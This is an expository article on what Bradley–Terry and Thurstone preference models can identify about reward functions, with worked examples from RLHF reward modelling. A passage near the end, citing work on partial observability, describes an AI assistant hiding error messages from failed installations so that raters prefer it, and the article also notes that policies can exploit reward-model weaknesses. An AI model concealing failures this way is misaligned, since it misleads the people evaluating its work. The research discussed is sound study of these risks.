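# Identifiability of reward functions in Bradley–Terry and Thurstone preference models

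## Rewards, choice probabilities and what it means to identify a reward

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are statistical models of paired comparison. Each assigns every item an unobserved number, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another depends on the difference between their numbers. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed his model in 1927. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same formula for tournament results in the 1920s. Statisticians have used such models to rank sports teams, chess players and consumer products. Developers of large language models now use them, especially the Bradley–Terry model, to turn human judgements about pairs of answers into a numerical score for each answer.

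That score is the reward. Economists call it utility when they study the choices of shoppers and commuters. Raters never report the reward, only which of two answers they prefer. The question of identifiability is how much we could learn about the rewards if we knew exactly how often raters would choose each answer over each of the others. That depends on how we assume rewards affect choices.

### How pairwise labels train a language model

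*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method of the same name (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

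Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer. A pairwise label like this records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much.

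The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by a small layer that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair, training subtracts the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns that difference into a predicted probability of the rater's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of about 0.13, while a difference of −2 gives a probability of 0.12 and a loss of about 2.13. Training therefore has the strongest effect on pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

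The last step treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this step, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The objective depends on the size of the rewards, because it averages them across responses and weighs the average against the divergence at a fixed rate, but the labels behind those rewards record only which response was better.

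Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this method, like the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, identifies only reward differences, and only for the options that the comparisons cover.

### The general model

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both cases of one formula:

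P(A chosen over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)).

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. The left-hand side is the choice probability, the chance that a rater picks A. F is the link function, an increasing function that turns a reward gap into a probability. Using the logistic function as F gives the Bradley–Terry model, and using the normal distribution function gives Case V, the simplest form of Thurstone's model. Both functions follow from assumptions about random noise in a rater's judgement.

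If raters must pick one response and the order of presentation makes no difference, the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to one, so F(−g) = 1 − F(g) for every gap g. In particular, F(0) = 1/2, so raters choose each of two equally good responses half the time.

The formula is restrictive because the choice probability depends only on the reward gap. If two poems differ in reward by 1 and two proofs also differ by 1, a formula with the same link for all pairs predicts that raters will choose the better poem exactly as often as the better proof, even if they find proofs far harder to judge.

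If three responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 3 and the link function is logistic, raters choose B over A with probability 0.73, C over B with 0.88, and C over A with 0.95.

A probability of 0.73 that B is chosen over A could mean that a single rater, shown the pair many times, picks B 73 per cent of the time, or that 73 per cent of raters always pick B and the rest always pick A. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the randomness as mistakes by a human labeller. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, interprets the same formula as variation in individuals' valuations around a common mean. A dataset with one label per pair is not enough to distinguish inconsistency from disagreement, and where people do disagree, the fitted reward depends on how the model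 pools their choices.

### Identification and estimation

If 100 raters compare A and B and 70 choose B, the natural estimate of the probability of choosing B is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05. With 10,000 labels, the standard error would be about 0.005. Estimation concerns how fast this error falls as labels are added and how to make it fall faster.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, defines the study of identification as the attempt to characterise the conclusions a researcher could draw from a sample of unlimited size. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the concept in econometrics, asks roughly the same thing, whether we would know the parameter if we knew the population behind the data. He adds that identification logically precedes estimation, because no estimator can be consistent for a parameter that is not identified.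 For reward models, this means that some uncertainty about rewards will remain however many labels are collected. More labels of the same kind make estimates of the choice probabilities more precise, but they cannot distinguish between two reward functions that imply the same choice probabilities.

The practical way to find out what is identified is to look for every reward function that, paired with a link the assumptions allow, gives the true choice probabilities. These reward functions, including the true one, make up the identified set. Lewbel calls its members observationally equivalent, and says that a parameter is point identified when the set has a single member.

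In the example, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the candidate rewards might be 0, 2 and 6. Under the logistic link, these rewards fail because they make B beat A with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73. If the link can be any increasing curve, the same rewards fit. The link F(g) = σ(g/2) halves every gap before applying the logistic function, and it reproduces all three probabilities exactly. The weaker assumption about the link therefore makes more reward functions consistent with the same data.

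Rewards are never point identified in this model, because the formula contains only differences. As Lambert notes for the Bradley–Terry case, adding the same constant to every score leaves every choice probability unchanged. A useful answer therefore describes the identified set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. Skalse and colleagues do so by listing the transformations that turn one member of the set into another, and say that a data source determines the reward "up to" those transformations. They also point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the set leads to the same result in use. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) accordingly defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset is enough to infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This standard is looser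 than recovering the reward itself, and it is specific to finding optimal policies.

### Three degrees of knowledge

Three answers recur, and the rewards 0, 1 and 3 are enough to show how they differ.

Rewards are known **up to an additive constant** when every gap between them is known exactly but the zero point is not. Adding 5 to each reward gives 5, 6 and 8, but the gaps are still 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 6 for a response to one prompt and 4 for a response to another is therefore no evidence that the first response answers its prompt better.

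**Up to shift and scale.** Suppose A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 3. Doubling each reward and then adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 11. The gaps grow from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, but the gap between B and C is still twice the gap between A and B. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but the ratio of two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

A known link function fixes the unit of reward. Under the logistic link, a gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73 per cent of the time. If the amount of noise is unknown, the unit is no longer fixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows this for a reward model that learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response, with normal noise. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number does not change any choice probability. Lewbel gives the general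 version for models in which an outcome depends on a weighted sum of variables through some increasing function. The data can determine the weights if the function is known, but if it is unknown, doubling the weights can be offset by redefining the function.

**Ordering only.** Taking square roots changes the rewards to 0, 1 and about 1.73. This preserves their order, as any increasing transformation would, but the gap between A and B is now larger than the gap between B and C, where before it was half the size. Two scales that rank every pair of responses the same way can therefore disagree about which policy has the higher average reward. A policy that produces A or C with equal probability averages 1.5 on the original scale, which beats the reward of 1 from always producing B. On the square-root scale it averages about 0.87, so always producing B is better.

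### Why errors carry information

It seems odd that yes-or-no judgements could reveal the size of anything. They can because raters are unreliable, and unreliable in a particular way.

If a rater never errs and picks B over A, C over B and C over A every time, all three choice probabilities equal 1. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C fit these data, but so do 0, 1 and 100, so the data reveal only the ordering. Suppose instead that she errs more often when the gap in reward is smaller, and that she picks B over A 73 per cent of the time and C over B 88 per cent of the time. The difference between the two error rates is then evidence that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B.

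Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of an agent's states and actions. Comparisons with logistic noise leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones, because the noise reveals how much better one trajectory is (cardinal information), while error-free choices reveal only which is better (ordinal information).

A rater's errors reveal the size of the reward gap between two responses only if the error rate varies with the gap in a known way. If the rater made a mistake in one comparison in ten regardless of the gap, the better response in every pair would win 90 per cent of the time, and the data would again show only the ordering. Skalse and colleagues say that their result depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not support it.

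Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to convert comparisons into approximate rewards, up to a constant, when the link is known and its slope stays above some positive number. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then use these rewards. If the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even when only two candidate links remain. It can also be impossible to determine when the link jumps straight from 0 to 1, as it does for a rater who never errs.

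Even when the link F is unknown, comparisons show which of two responses has the higher reward. Since F(0) = 1/2, it is the one that wins more than half the time, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) builds a learning algorithm on this fact. The algorithm uses the comparisons to estimate only the sign of each reward difference, which is far easier to recover than the size and doesn't require knowing the link.

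### What each assumption identifies

The main results correspond to three assumptions about the link function. They apply when raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt and the choice probabilities are known exactly.

| Assumption about the link | What the choice probabilities identify | Rewards that 0, 1, 3 could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same for every pair | Every reward gap, so rewards up to an additive constant | 5, 6, 8 |
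| Unknown, but shared by all pairs | The ordering of responses and the ordering of gaps; on a rich enough set of responses, rewards up to shift and scale | 5, 7, 11 |
| Unknown, and possibly different for each pair | The ordering of responses only | 0, 1, 1.73 |

Standard reward modelling belongs in the top row because it assumes a logistic link before using any labels. Kallus warns that choosing the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards, and instead uses the setting in the middle row.

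The condition "rich enough" in that row is needed because comparing only A, B and C does not determine the rewards up to a shift and change of scale. The probabilities 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 also fit the rewards 0, 1 and 2.5, since some increasing curve passes through 0.73 at a gap of 1, 0.88 at a gap of 1.5 and 0.95 at a gap of 2.5. No shift and change of scale turns 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 2.5. Three responses therefore determine the order of the gaps but not their ratio. Kallus gives a sufficient condition that requires much more variety. For any gap within the range of the data and any sufficiently small second gap, some prompt must have three responses whose rewards are separated by the two gaps in succession, and all three pairs must be among those that raters might compare.

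## Recovering reward gaps when the link is known

If the link F is known and strictly increasing, applying its inverse to the probability of choosing one response over another gives the gap between their rewards. The rest of the proof only requires adding these gaps. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry model, Case V of Thurstone's model and any other model with such a link.

### Inverting the link and adding the gaps

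Take three responses to one prompt, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Suppose raters choose 1 over 2 with probability 0.7, and 2 over 3 with probability 0.8. Under the logistic link, solving P = σ(g) for the gap g gives

g = ln(P / (1 − P)),

the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, so r(1) − r(2) = ln(7/3) = 0.847. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so r(2) − r(3) = ln 4 = 1.386.

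Responses 1 and 3 don't need to be compared directly, because the reward gap between them is the sum of the other two gaps, 0.847 and 1.386, or about 2.23. The logistic function converts this gap to a probability of 0.903 that response 1 is preferred to response 3. Wang and colleagues use the probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903 in an example where the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Setting the reward of response 3 to zero instead gives rewards of 2.23, 1.39 and 0, with the same gaps.

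To prove the general result, suppose that two reward functions r and r′ both reproduce the true choice probabilities under the same link. Then for every pair of responses A and B that raters compare,

F(r(A) − r(B)) = F(r′(A) − r′(B)).

A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice, so the two gaps must be equal. Rearranging gives r′(A) − r(A) = r′(B) − r(B), so r′ differs from r by the same amount at A and B. If raters also compare B with C, the difference is the same at C, and likewise along any chain of compared pairs. If such chains reach every response, r′ is r plus a constant. Conversely, adding a constant to every reward leaves every gap, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. The identified set is therefore all functions r + c, where c is a real number.

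Anyone fitting the model has to pick a value of c. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues, 2025), which covers both the normal and logistic links, sets the first item's value to zero. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) sets the sum of the values to zero. These choices are conventions, so a negative reward under either doesn't mean that the response is bad.

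The choice of link matters more. Under the normal link of Case V, with noise scaled so that F is the standard normal distribution function, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 give gaps of 0.524 and 0.842. The predicted probability of preferring 1 to 3 is then 0.914 instead of 0.903. Comparing 1 with 3 directly would therefore test the link, but reliably telling these two predictions apart would take several thousand labels on each pair.

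A known link also restricts which choice probabilities are possible. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters. With ten responses, 45 probabilities must all follow from nine gaps. The gaps around any closed loop must therefore add up to zero. If raters chose 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, each with probability 0.7, the three gaps would add up to 2.54 instead of zero, and no reward function would fit. The proof shows how to recover rewards but assumes that they exist.

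### Which responses the comparisons connect

The chains in the proof are paths in a graph that has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that raters compare. If the graph is connected, meaning a path joins every two points, the choice probabilities determine all the reward gaps. Fang and colleagues therefore define identifiability relative to this graph, and they note that the result extends from the logistic link to other comparison models.

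Suppose there are two more responses, 4 and 5, which raters compare only with each other, choosing 4 with probability 0.6. The gap between 4 and 5 is then 0.405. Rewards of 0.405 and 0 for the new pair, which make response 4 worse than response 1, fit the data just as well as rewards of 10.405 and 10, which make it far better. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, credits a 1957 paper by Ford with the observation that if two groups are never compared, there is no basis for rating any member of one against any member of the other.

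Each disconnected group has its own free constant, and a single comparison between two groups removes one of these constants. If raters choose 3 and 4 equally often, the gap between those two is zero, and the gap between 1 and 5 is 2.23 + 0 + 0.41, or about 2.64.

Missing connections also affect direct preference optimisation. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses and raters compare only 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Given the reference policy, the labels determine how to divide probability within each pair, but not how much probability each pair should receive in total. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2025) notes more generally that the method's loss can have several minimisers, only one of which corresponds to the true reward, because the Bradley–Terry model does not always have a unique best fit. Language models can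 produce far more responses than raters will compare, so most possible responses to a prompt have no connection to the others.

One link between two groups is enough for identification, but it may give a poor estimate. Han and colleagues measure this by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each additional comparison of a pair lowers the resistance between the two. Their bound on the error in an estimated gap has one term that grows with the square root of the resistance between the two responses, and another that depends on how well connected the whole network is. If ten links in a row separate two responses, with 100 comparisons on each link, the resistance between them is ten times what 100 direct comparisons would give, so the first term is about three times as large. Additional routes between the two responses lower the resistance and so reduce the error.

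### One constant for each prompt

If the comparisons connect all the responses within each prompt, they determine r(x, y), the reward of response y to prompt x, up to a constant c(x). This constant can differ from prompt to prompt because no comparison joins responses to different prompts.

This would seem to be a serious gap in what the data reveal, since a dataset with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 unknown constants. Yet all of them cancel when the rewards are used to compare policies. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a policy gives response y to prompt x. With the constant included, its average reward on that prompt is

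Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) + c(x)] = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) + c(x),

where the sums run over responses y. The constant comes out of the sum because the probabilities add up to one, and it is the same for every policy. In the example, a policy that always gives response 2 has an average reward of 1.39, and a policy that gives 1 or 3 with equal probability has an average of 1.12. Adding 100 to all three rewards raises both averages by 100 and leaves the difference at 0.27.

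The same holds when we average over many prompts, because the policy does not choose which prompts users send. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy does not depend on the rewards, so the constants do not affect it either. The best policy is therefore the same for any choice of constants.

Any difference that a trained reward model shows between responses to different prompts comes from the way the network generalises from comparisons within prompts.

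### Why the best-fitting rewards can be infinite

So far the argument has used the true choice probabilities. With a finite number of labels, the usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Sometimes no finite rewards maximize that probability, even when the comparisons connect every response.

Suppose raters compare responses 1 and 2 ten times and choose response 1 every time. Under the logistic link, the log-likelihood of a gap g is 10 ln σ(g), which is −1.27 at a gap of 2 and −0.07 at a gap of 5. It keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximises it. But the true gap may well be modest. If it is 2.2, response 1 wins 90 per cent of the time, and it wins all ten comparisons in about 35 per cent of samples.

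Ford found the exact condition under which a finite and unique maximum-likelihood estimate exists. In Hunter's statement of it, however we split the responses into two groups, some response in each group must beat some response in the other at least once. If one group wins every comparison with the other, adding the same positive amount to all the rewards in the winning group always increases the likelihood. This happens even when a single response beats all its opponents, and its estimated reward then goes to infinity.

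Ford's condition depends on who won as well as which pairs raters compared, so a connected dataset can fail it. If every true probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, more labels will eventually fix the problem. A response that wins 95 per cent of the time against its only opponent has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of ten comparisons, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of winning all of 100. Han and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of items, the maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true values if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons for each compared pair keeps growing.

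More labels of this kind may never be collected. If a dataset contains one pair of responses for each prompt and one label for each pair, the chosen response has won all its comparisons, and Ford's condition fails for every prompt. Fitting a separate, unrestricted reward to each response would then make every gap infinite. A reward model has some protection because the same network scores all the responses, so a change that widens one gap may narrow or reverse another. But sharing a network also makes the sizes of the gaps depend heavily on that network. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that, without an explicit signal of preference strength, standard reward learning can learn it only by generalising between comparisons. Many labels on similar pairs can substitute for repeated labels on one pair, provided the network groups together pairs whose true gaps are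 similar.

Fang and colleagues mention two other remedies, a penalty on large rewards and a prior distribution over them. Both can guarantee a finite estimate, but when the labels are consistent with any large gap, the estimate depends on the penalty or prior chosen. In the example with ten straight wins, subtracting 0.1 × g² from the log-likelihood gives an estimated gap of 2.8, while subtracting 0.01 × g² gives 4.7.

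### Flat links and error-free choices

Even when the estimate is finite, large gaps are much harder to measure than small ones. The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero and flattens as the gap grows, so when one response wins nearly every time, a small error in its win probability produces a large error in the gap. Raising the probability by 0.009 increases the gap by 0.04 when it starts at 0.500, but by 2.3 when it starts at 0.990.

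Wang and colleagues assume that the slope of the link is at least some positive α over the whole range of possible gaps. They show that a number of labels proportional to 1/(α²ε²) is then enough to estimate a gap to within ε, so halving α quadruples the number. This bound covers every such link. Under the logistic link, the number of labels grows only as 1/α, because the results vary less when one response nearly always wins. For a standard error of 0.1 in the gap, the logistic link requires about 400 labels when the choice probability is 0.5, about 1,100 when it is 0.903 and about 10,000 when it is 0.99.

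An intermediate response can help with estimating large gaps. If two responses are 6 units apart, the better one wins 99.75 per cent of the time, so direct comparisons give little information about the size of the gap. Splitting the same number of labels between comparisons of each response with one halfway between them cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of more than four. For smaller gaps, direct comparison is better. Estimating the gap between responses 1 and 3 through response 2, for example, nearly doubles the variance.

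If the link is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 when the gap turns positive, the better response always wins. Every positive gap then gives the same probability, so the link has no inverse. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy can then be impossible to determine. In their example, raters always choose outcome 1 over outcome 2, 2 over 3, and 1 over 3. An agent must pick between an action that leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability and an action that always leads to outcome 2.

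| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Average for the first action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of rewards | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | Second |
| Second set of rewards | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | First |

Both sets of rewards fit every choice perfectly, but they lead to opposite actions. More labels would not help, because raters would only repeat the same three choices.

Wang and colleagues state their lemma for links whose slope has no positive lower bound, such as the step function. This condition also includes some links that do identify reward gaps. The slope of the logistic curve, for example, gets arbitrarily close to zero as gaps grow, but the curve is never completely flat, so exact probabilities still determine every gap. For identification, it is enough that the link is strictly increasing over the gaps between the responses that raters compare. The lower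 bound on the slope is needed to limit the number of labels.

If a link rises at first and then levels off, a gap too large to measure directly can still be recovered by adding smaller gaps between intermediate responses. Suppose F rises in a straight line from 1/2 at a gap of 0 to 1 at a gap of 2, and stays there. If two responses are 3 units apart, the better one always wins, so comparing them directly shows only that the gap is at least 2. If a third response has a reward halfway between theirs, each of the two shorter comparisons gives a probability of 0.875, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5, and the two gaps add up to 3. This method fails when F is a step function, because every comparison between responses with unequal rewards then gives a probability of 0 or 1, however close the rewards are.

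### Whole trajectories and single steps

The inversion works the same way when raters compare sequences of actions, such as two attempts by a robot at the same task. The quantity in the link is then the return, which is the sum of the rewards from each step, usually with later rewards weighted less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on.

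Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) summarise the argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The logistic function has an inverse, so the choice probabilities determine the difference in return between any two trajectories, and therefore all returns up to a constant. This is enough to find the best policy, because a policy's value is its average return and the constant adds the same amount to every policy.

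The rewards for the individual steps are another matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole trajectories leave them open to a change known as potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, with zero for states where the task has ended. Then replace the reward R for each step from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole trajectory, every potential cancels except that of the starting state.

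For example, suppose a task has two steps, with rewards of 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the state between the steps has a potential of 5 and the others have a potential of zero, the first reward becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the second becomes 2 − 5 = −3. The return is still 5.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. The second step had the higher of the two original rewards and now has the lower, but this change can't be detected by comparing complete trajectories.

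If the potential has the same value k in every starting state, every return falls by k and the choice probabilities stay the same. Skalse and colleagues show that the only remaining ambiguity comes from such potentials and from arbitrary changes to the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. The potentials do not affect which policy is best, but the rewards for unreachable steps could matter if someone later used the learned reward in an environment where those steps were possible.

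The theorem assumes that raters also compare trajectories with different starting states. If they only compare trajectories that start in the same state, the potential can take a different value in each starting state without affecting any choice. These values are the sequential version of the constant for each prompt, with the prompt as the starting state. They also cancel when comparing policies, because shaping lowers the average return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states.

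Comparing fragments of trajectories can remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider a rater who compares all possible fragments, including single steps and the empty fragment, which has a return of zero. The probability that the rater prefers a step to the empty fragment determines the reward for that step, with no free constant. In the example, the rater would prefer the first step to the empty fragment with probability 0.73 if its reward were 1, and with probability 0.996 if it were 5.5. Such comparisons are hard for people to make, because the rater would have to count only the reward earned during the step and ignore whether it leads somewhere promising.

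Fragments also make error-free choices somewhat more informative than they were in the example with three outcomes. A choice between one step and two other steps in succession shows whether the single step's reward exceeds the discounted sum of the other two, which an ordering of individual rewards may not show. According to Skalse and colleagues, however, error-free comparisons of fragments never reveal the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they reveal only the ordering of the rewards for individual steps and which of them are positive, negative or zero.

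All of these results concern the quantity that the rater judges. Lang and colleagues study the case where raters see only part of a trajectory. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. A rater who sees no errors may believe the installation succeeded and prefer the attempt in which the assistant hid them. If the same behaviour always produces the same observations, inverting the link recovers the returns that the rater believes the trajectories have, up to a constant. The policy that maximises these believed returns can differ from the one that maximises the true returns. Modelling the rater's beliefs correctly can sometimes recover the true returns up to a constant, but in other cases some ambiguity remains however many comparisons are collected.

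## How the noise model determines the link

Psychologists and economists derive link functions from random utility models, in which a rater's perception of each response is partly random. When she reads response A, she perceives r(A) + ε(A), its reward plus some noise. She perceives r(B) + ε(B) for response B, and she chooses the response with the larger sum. She therefore chooses A whenever

ε(B) − ε(A) < r(A) − r(B).

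If B's noise minus A's noise has the same distribution for every pair (A, B), the probability of choosing A is F(r(A) − r(B)), where the link F is the cumulative distribution function of that noise difference.

If the two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero even when the noise is asymmetric, so F(0) = 1/2. If the noise is bounded, the link reaches 1 at a finite gap and stays there for larger gaps.

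*A Law of Comparative Judgment* illustrates this kind of noise with handwriting specimens. A judge may see more excellence in the same specimen on one occasion than on another. Thurstone called the standard deviation of these fluctuations the specimen's discriminal dispersion.

### Normal noise gives the normal link

In Case V of Thurstone's model, every response has normal noise with the same standard deviation s. If the noise terms are independent, their difference is also normal, with variance s² + s² = 2s². Dividing by its standard deviation gives

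P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (s√2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Thurstone measured rewards in units of s, so he multiplied the value read from a normal table by 1.4142. A choice probability of 0.7 then gives a gap of 0.742. The gap of 0.524 given earlier for the same probability comes from setting the standard deviation of the noise difference to 1 instead.

The noise terms don't have to be independent. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the link is still normal, and the variance of the difference becomes 2s²(1 − ρ). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that a positive common correlation acts like an extra noise term shared by all the responses. This shared term raises or lowers every perceived reward by the same amount, so it never changes which one is largest.

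### Gumbel noise gives the logistic link

The logistic link follows from noise with the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential:

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^−x).

This distribution is skewed to the right and has a standard deviation of about 1.28. Yellott credits Eric Holman and Anthony Marley with showing that it leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The proof treats the choice as a race in which the first option to finish is chosen.

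1. Let T = e^−ε. Then P(T > t) = e^−t, so T behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, once per unit of time on average.
2. The rater chooses A when r(A) + ε(A) is greater than r(B) + ε(B). This is the same as T(A)e^−r(A) being less than T(B)e^−r(B).
3. These two quantities are waiting times for alarms with average rates e^r(A) and e^r(B). An alarm with rate a goes off before an independent alarm with rate b with probability a/(a + b).

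The probability of choosing A is therefore e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). With rewards of 1 and 0, the rates are 2.72 and 1, so this probability is 2.72/3.72, or 0.73.

With more than two responses, the same noise model gives each one a probability of e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all of them. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived this formula in 1959 without a noise model, from an axiom implying that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

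Yellott also gives a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses a drink from one serving each of coffee, tea and milk, and then from ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only those with Gumbel noise always have this property. With normal noise, the favourite drink would be chosen more often as the number of servings grew.

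### The unit of noise

Choices reveal rewards only relative to the size of the noise, as *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) notes for a model in which measured features of each comparison also affect the result. Analysts usually choose a unit to fix the scale. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets the standard deviation in Thurstone's model to 1. The usual form of the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit by using the standard logistic function. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* allows the noise to vary between items and uses one item's dispersion as the unit.

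Determining every reward gap requires knowing the link's width as well as its shape. If the shape is known but the width is not, rewards are known only up to shift and scale, so the identified set contains every function a·r + c with a > 0.

The noise scale matters when comparing datasets. Suppose two groups of raters share the rewards 0, 1 and 3 for responses A, B and C, but the noise in the second group is twice as large. The first group chooses B over A with probability 0.73, and the second with probability 0.62. Fitting the standard Bradley–Terry model to each group separately gives rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for the first and 0, 0.5 and 1.5 for the second. The second group's fitted rewards are smaller only because its judgements are less consistent, but it can look as if those raters care half as much about the differences. In both groups, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between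 A and B.

### Where the logistic and normal links disagree

The logistic and normal curves look alike, but they differ by more than a choice of unit. No single scale factor converts the reward gaps that one curve assigns to choice probabilities into the gaps that the other assigns.

| Choice probability | Gap under the logistic link | Gap under the normal link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.524 | 1.62 |
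| 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.282 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.326 | 1.98 |

The ratio varies from row to row, so the links differ in more than their units. Rescaling the normal gaps to match the logistic ones at a probability of 0.7 leaves them 6 per cent too small at 0.9 and 18 per cent too small at 0.99.

The logistic and normal links imply different reward gaps because their tails differ. Under the logistic link, the chance that the worse response wins falls roughly as e^−g for large gaps g, so each tenfold drop in that chance adds about 2.3 to the gap. Under the normal link, the chance falls roughly as e^(−g²/2), so each tenfold drop adds less than the one before. Raising the better response's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 1.04 to the gap, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.76. The largest gaps therefore depend most on the assumed tail.

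The choice of link can change which policy looks better. Suppose raters choose response 1 over 2 with probability 0.99 and response 2 over 3 with probability 0.7, and never compare 1 with 3. The logistic and normal links both fit these two probabilities exactly. One policy always gives response 2, and another gives response 1 with probability 1/6 and response 3 with probability 5/6. If response 2 has a reward of zero, the mixed policy averages (4.595 − 5 × 0.847)/6, or about 0.06, under the logistic link, so it is better than always giving response 2. Under the normal link it averages (2.326 − 5 × 0.524)/6, or about −0.05, so it is worse.

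Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, say that analysts typically prefer the logistic distribution because its heavier tails fit real data better and it is easier to compute with. Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of his scale, spacing the specimens so that a judge's fluctuations would follow it. But he thought data could show this definition to be wrong, because a spacing that makes the fluctuations normal for one specimen might not do so for the others. He suggested trying other distributions to see which left the smallest errors in the predicted choices.

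### What choices reveal about the noise

The noise distribution determines the link, but different noise distributions can produce the same link. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, describes the Bradley–Terry model as the special case where the scores have Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape. Its proof assumes only that the difference between two scores has a logistic distribution with a scale of 1.

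Other noise distributions besides the Gumbel also have logistic differences. Reversing the sign of Gumbel noise, so that the longer tail is on the left, gives the same link because the difference between two noise terms is symmetric. Yellott shows that there are less obvious alternatives. Any distribution can be described as a combination of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Subtracting one noise term from another with the same distribution cancels the phases, so only the amplitudes affect the result. Different noise distributions can therefore give the same link. Yellott cites a 1964 construction by R. G. Laha of noise that is neither Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel but still gives the logistic link. Its formula fills a page, and Yellott thinks nobody would want to base a theory of choice on it.

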